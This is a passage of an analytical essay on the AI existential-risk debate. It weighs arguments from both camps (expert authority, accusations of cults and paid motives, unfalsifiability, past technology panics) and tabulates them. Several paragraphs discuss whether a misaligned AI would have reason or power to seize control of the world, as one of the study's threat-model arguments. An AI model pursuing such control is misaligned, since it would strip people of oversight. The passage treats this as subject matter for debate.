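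In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself," expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, a skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he also linked to a survey. Since Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction that May, safety advocates have often cited both men.

Safety advocates did start to cite experts once some agreed with them. Whether this was unfair depends on the rule they had followed earlier. If they had discounted AI researchers' opinions because the researchers hadn't examined the question, they could consistently listen to those who later did. Yudkowsky's phrase "steeped in these issues" fits that rule. But LeCun has spent years arguing about the question, so under that rule he has as much standing as his fellow laureates Hinton and Bengio. A safety advocate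 who quotes Hinton and Bengio but looks for a psychological explanation of LeCun's disagreement has broken the rule.

Yudkowsky does this a little differently. He seems to mention expert support when he has it, without ever treating it as very important. Alexander quotes the introduction to Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics, which calls his position "probably the majority view among theoretical physicists, if that counts for anything". This approach is at least consistent, although readers may well give the experts more weight than he does.

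Skeptics moved in the opposite direction. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, which appeared some months after the Time article, calls the number of worried experts "a poor substitute" for evidence. It then asks why so many intelligent people would agree on something unreasonable, and suggests that they are pessimistic about society, that they dislike the unknown, and that clever people are good at defending what they already feel. Andreessen concedes that some believers in the danger "are even actual innovators of the technology", but says a cult has pulled them in. By 2025 Sacks was attributing public alarm to donors, and Musk called Coxon's resignation a psy-op.

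In the 2010s, skeptics cited the experts' lack of concern as evidence against the danger. After 2023, skeptics treated the experts' concern as a symptom to be explained, not as evidence for it. But the skeptics in these examples are different people, and none of the examples shows one person praising the experts' judgment in 2014 and calling the same experts deluded in 2024. LeCun had no reason to switch, since he rejected the danger both before and after his fellow laureates accepted it.

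One rule in the forum post is better than the rest. The writer cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the finding that specialists tend to overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts get much less accurate over long periods. Both statements are general and would apply to an expert on pandemics or nuclear war as much as to one on AI. The second also undermines confident long-range forecasts that nothing will go wrong. The writer gets around this by starting from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero so far, but any species still around to calculate that rate would also get zero.

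### They laughed before, and they panicked before

Bregman uses his story about reasonable people who laughed at "crazy people" to remind readers of warnings that turned out to be right. Andreessen cites false alarms instead, saying that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic". He refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects examples.

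Jacobs asks in the margin whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would have bad effects, and if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Fifty false alarms would be nearly all the alarms if there had been two true ones over the same period, but only half if there had been fifty. Bregman's side has the same problem with its stories of vindicated eccentrics, because people rarely tell stories about the eccentrics who were wrong.

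Andreessen admits that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, and Bregman can rely on his count of predictions, so neither needs the history of past warnings. That history would become useful only if someone first collected all the serious warnings about new technologies from some period and then checked how they turned out.

### The six arguments side by side

| Argument | A skeptic's version | A safety advocate's version | Result of the swap |
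|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of credentials | Hallquist against Yudkowsky | Alexander against Hallquist | Fails as a rule against amateurs. Works as a demand that someone qualified check their work |
| Paid motives | Andreessen: "paid to be doomers" | Johnston: the charge fits the accusers too | Works as an equal discount, if giving up money also counts in a speaker's favor |
| Cult or strange conduct | Andreessen, Duncan and Gyges | A mild one: Alexander on Hallquist's New Atheism | Fails as evidence about AI. Works as a question about evaluators' independence |
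| Unfalsifiability | Barnett and colleagues against Yudkowsky and Soares | Mostly a defense: skeptics' theories are equally hard to refute | Works against extreme confidence on either side |
| Expert authority | Hanson's reader: AI researchers reject the warnings | Yudkowsky: "Many researchers steeped in these issues" | Works if the speaker decides who the experts are before learning what they think |
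| "They laughed at us before" | In reverse, Andreessen: people have always panicked | Bregman: people laughed at "crazy people" | Fails both ways without a full count |

Hand-picked examples can show that both sides have used an argument, but not how often each side uses it or which side is worse. The most quotable writers are usually the least careful, and the timing of a search also affects what it finds. Coxon's resignation prompted a rush of essays against safety advocates, so examples collected from September 2026 will include a lot of unfair skeptics. After a scandal at an AI company, the same search might find mostly unfair safety advocates.

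The pairs are also uneven. Hallquist was arguing about physics and diet, and he had signed up for cryonics, which makes him an odd representative of AI risk skeptics. For unfalsifiability and cults, the safety side's version is much weaker than the skeptics'. This could be because the safety side is more polite, or only because the search was not thorough enough. A proper comparison would draw articles at random from both sides over several years and remove the names. Readers from each camp would then mark every use of the six arguments without knowing which side it helped.

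### Arguing against one's own side

Some people in the dispute have been fairer to the other side than the rules require. In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs surveys that safety advocates often quote, published a long list of objections to the basic argument for AI existential risk. She wrote that an AI system's goals might differ from ours by too little to matter, or that it might care only about the near future and so have no reason to seize control of the world. She also wrote that humans owe much of their power to cooperation, so being smarter than any one of them might not be a decisive advantage.

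Grace also thought the argument might prove too much. Corporations can do things no individual can, and their goals don't quite match society's, yet they haven't wiped out anyone's future. Barnett and colleagues made a similar comparison three years later, writing that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but can't easily take over the world. Without the names, a reader would struggle to tell which passage came from the worried side.

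Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this kind of dispute in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He considers it bad form to explain why people hold a view before showing that the view is wrong, and says people should first consider an idea as though it had no author. He follows this rule in the book, spending several chapters arguing against the advice to almost always defer to others before he suggests that its appeal comes from anxiety and concern for status. He adds that he doesn't feel the status emotion in question himself, but this claim is convenient for him and readers can't check it.

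He is less patient in a passage of the Time article that Gyges reproduces, where he says that governments should make it clear that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". Some people who talk of arms races are worried about what China's government would do with a powerful AI, and he doesn't try to refute them in that passage.

The rule is also easy to satisfy, because nearly everyone thinks they have already refuted their opponents. Andreessen promises to consider the arguments on their merits, but he returns to motives within a few paragraphs, saying that he would not normally question them. Jacobs points out that Andreessen had already called some of his opponents venal and manipulative. Barnett and colleagues save their harshest label, "theology", for the end, and they warn readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares merely by calling them religious leaders. Their objections about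 evidence and gradual progress would stand without the label, whereas Andreessen's case without his remarks on motives and character would consist of some questions about falsifiability and the claim that AI isn't alive.

Jacobs is a skeptic who criticizes weak skepticism. He agrees with Andreessen's conclusion because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he writes that shouting about cults doesn't answer the question, and that Andreessen has no rational response even to a claim Jacobs considers extreme. Jacobs is less fair when he asks whether readers want this kind of person as one of their AI overlords.

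A reader of *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* who was, like its writer, fairly skeptical by the forum's standards objected that bias is as likely among optimists as among pessimists, and that once an idea is worth considering, people should mostly judge the arguments. The writer agreed that "armchair psychoanalysis isn't really useful", but defended adjusting for errors that a whole group is known to make, as planners do when they remember that projects usually run late. The distinction is sensible because people can check a group's record but not a stranger's motives. Adjusting for known errors would require safety advocates to lower their estimates if specialists do exaggerate the dangers of their own field. It would also require skeptics to expect faster progress than forecasters predict, because those forecasters greatly underestimated AI's results in mathematics.
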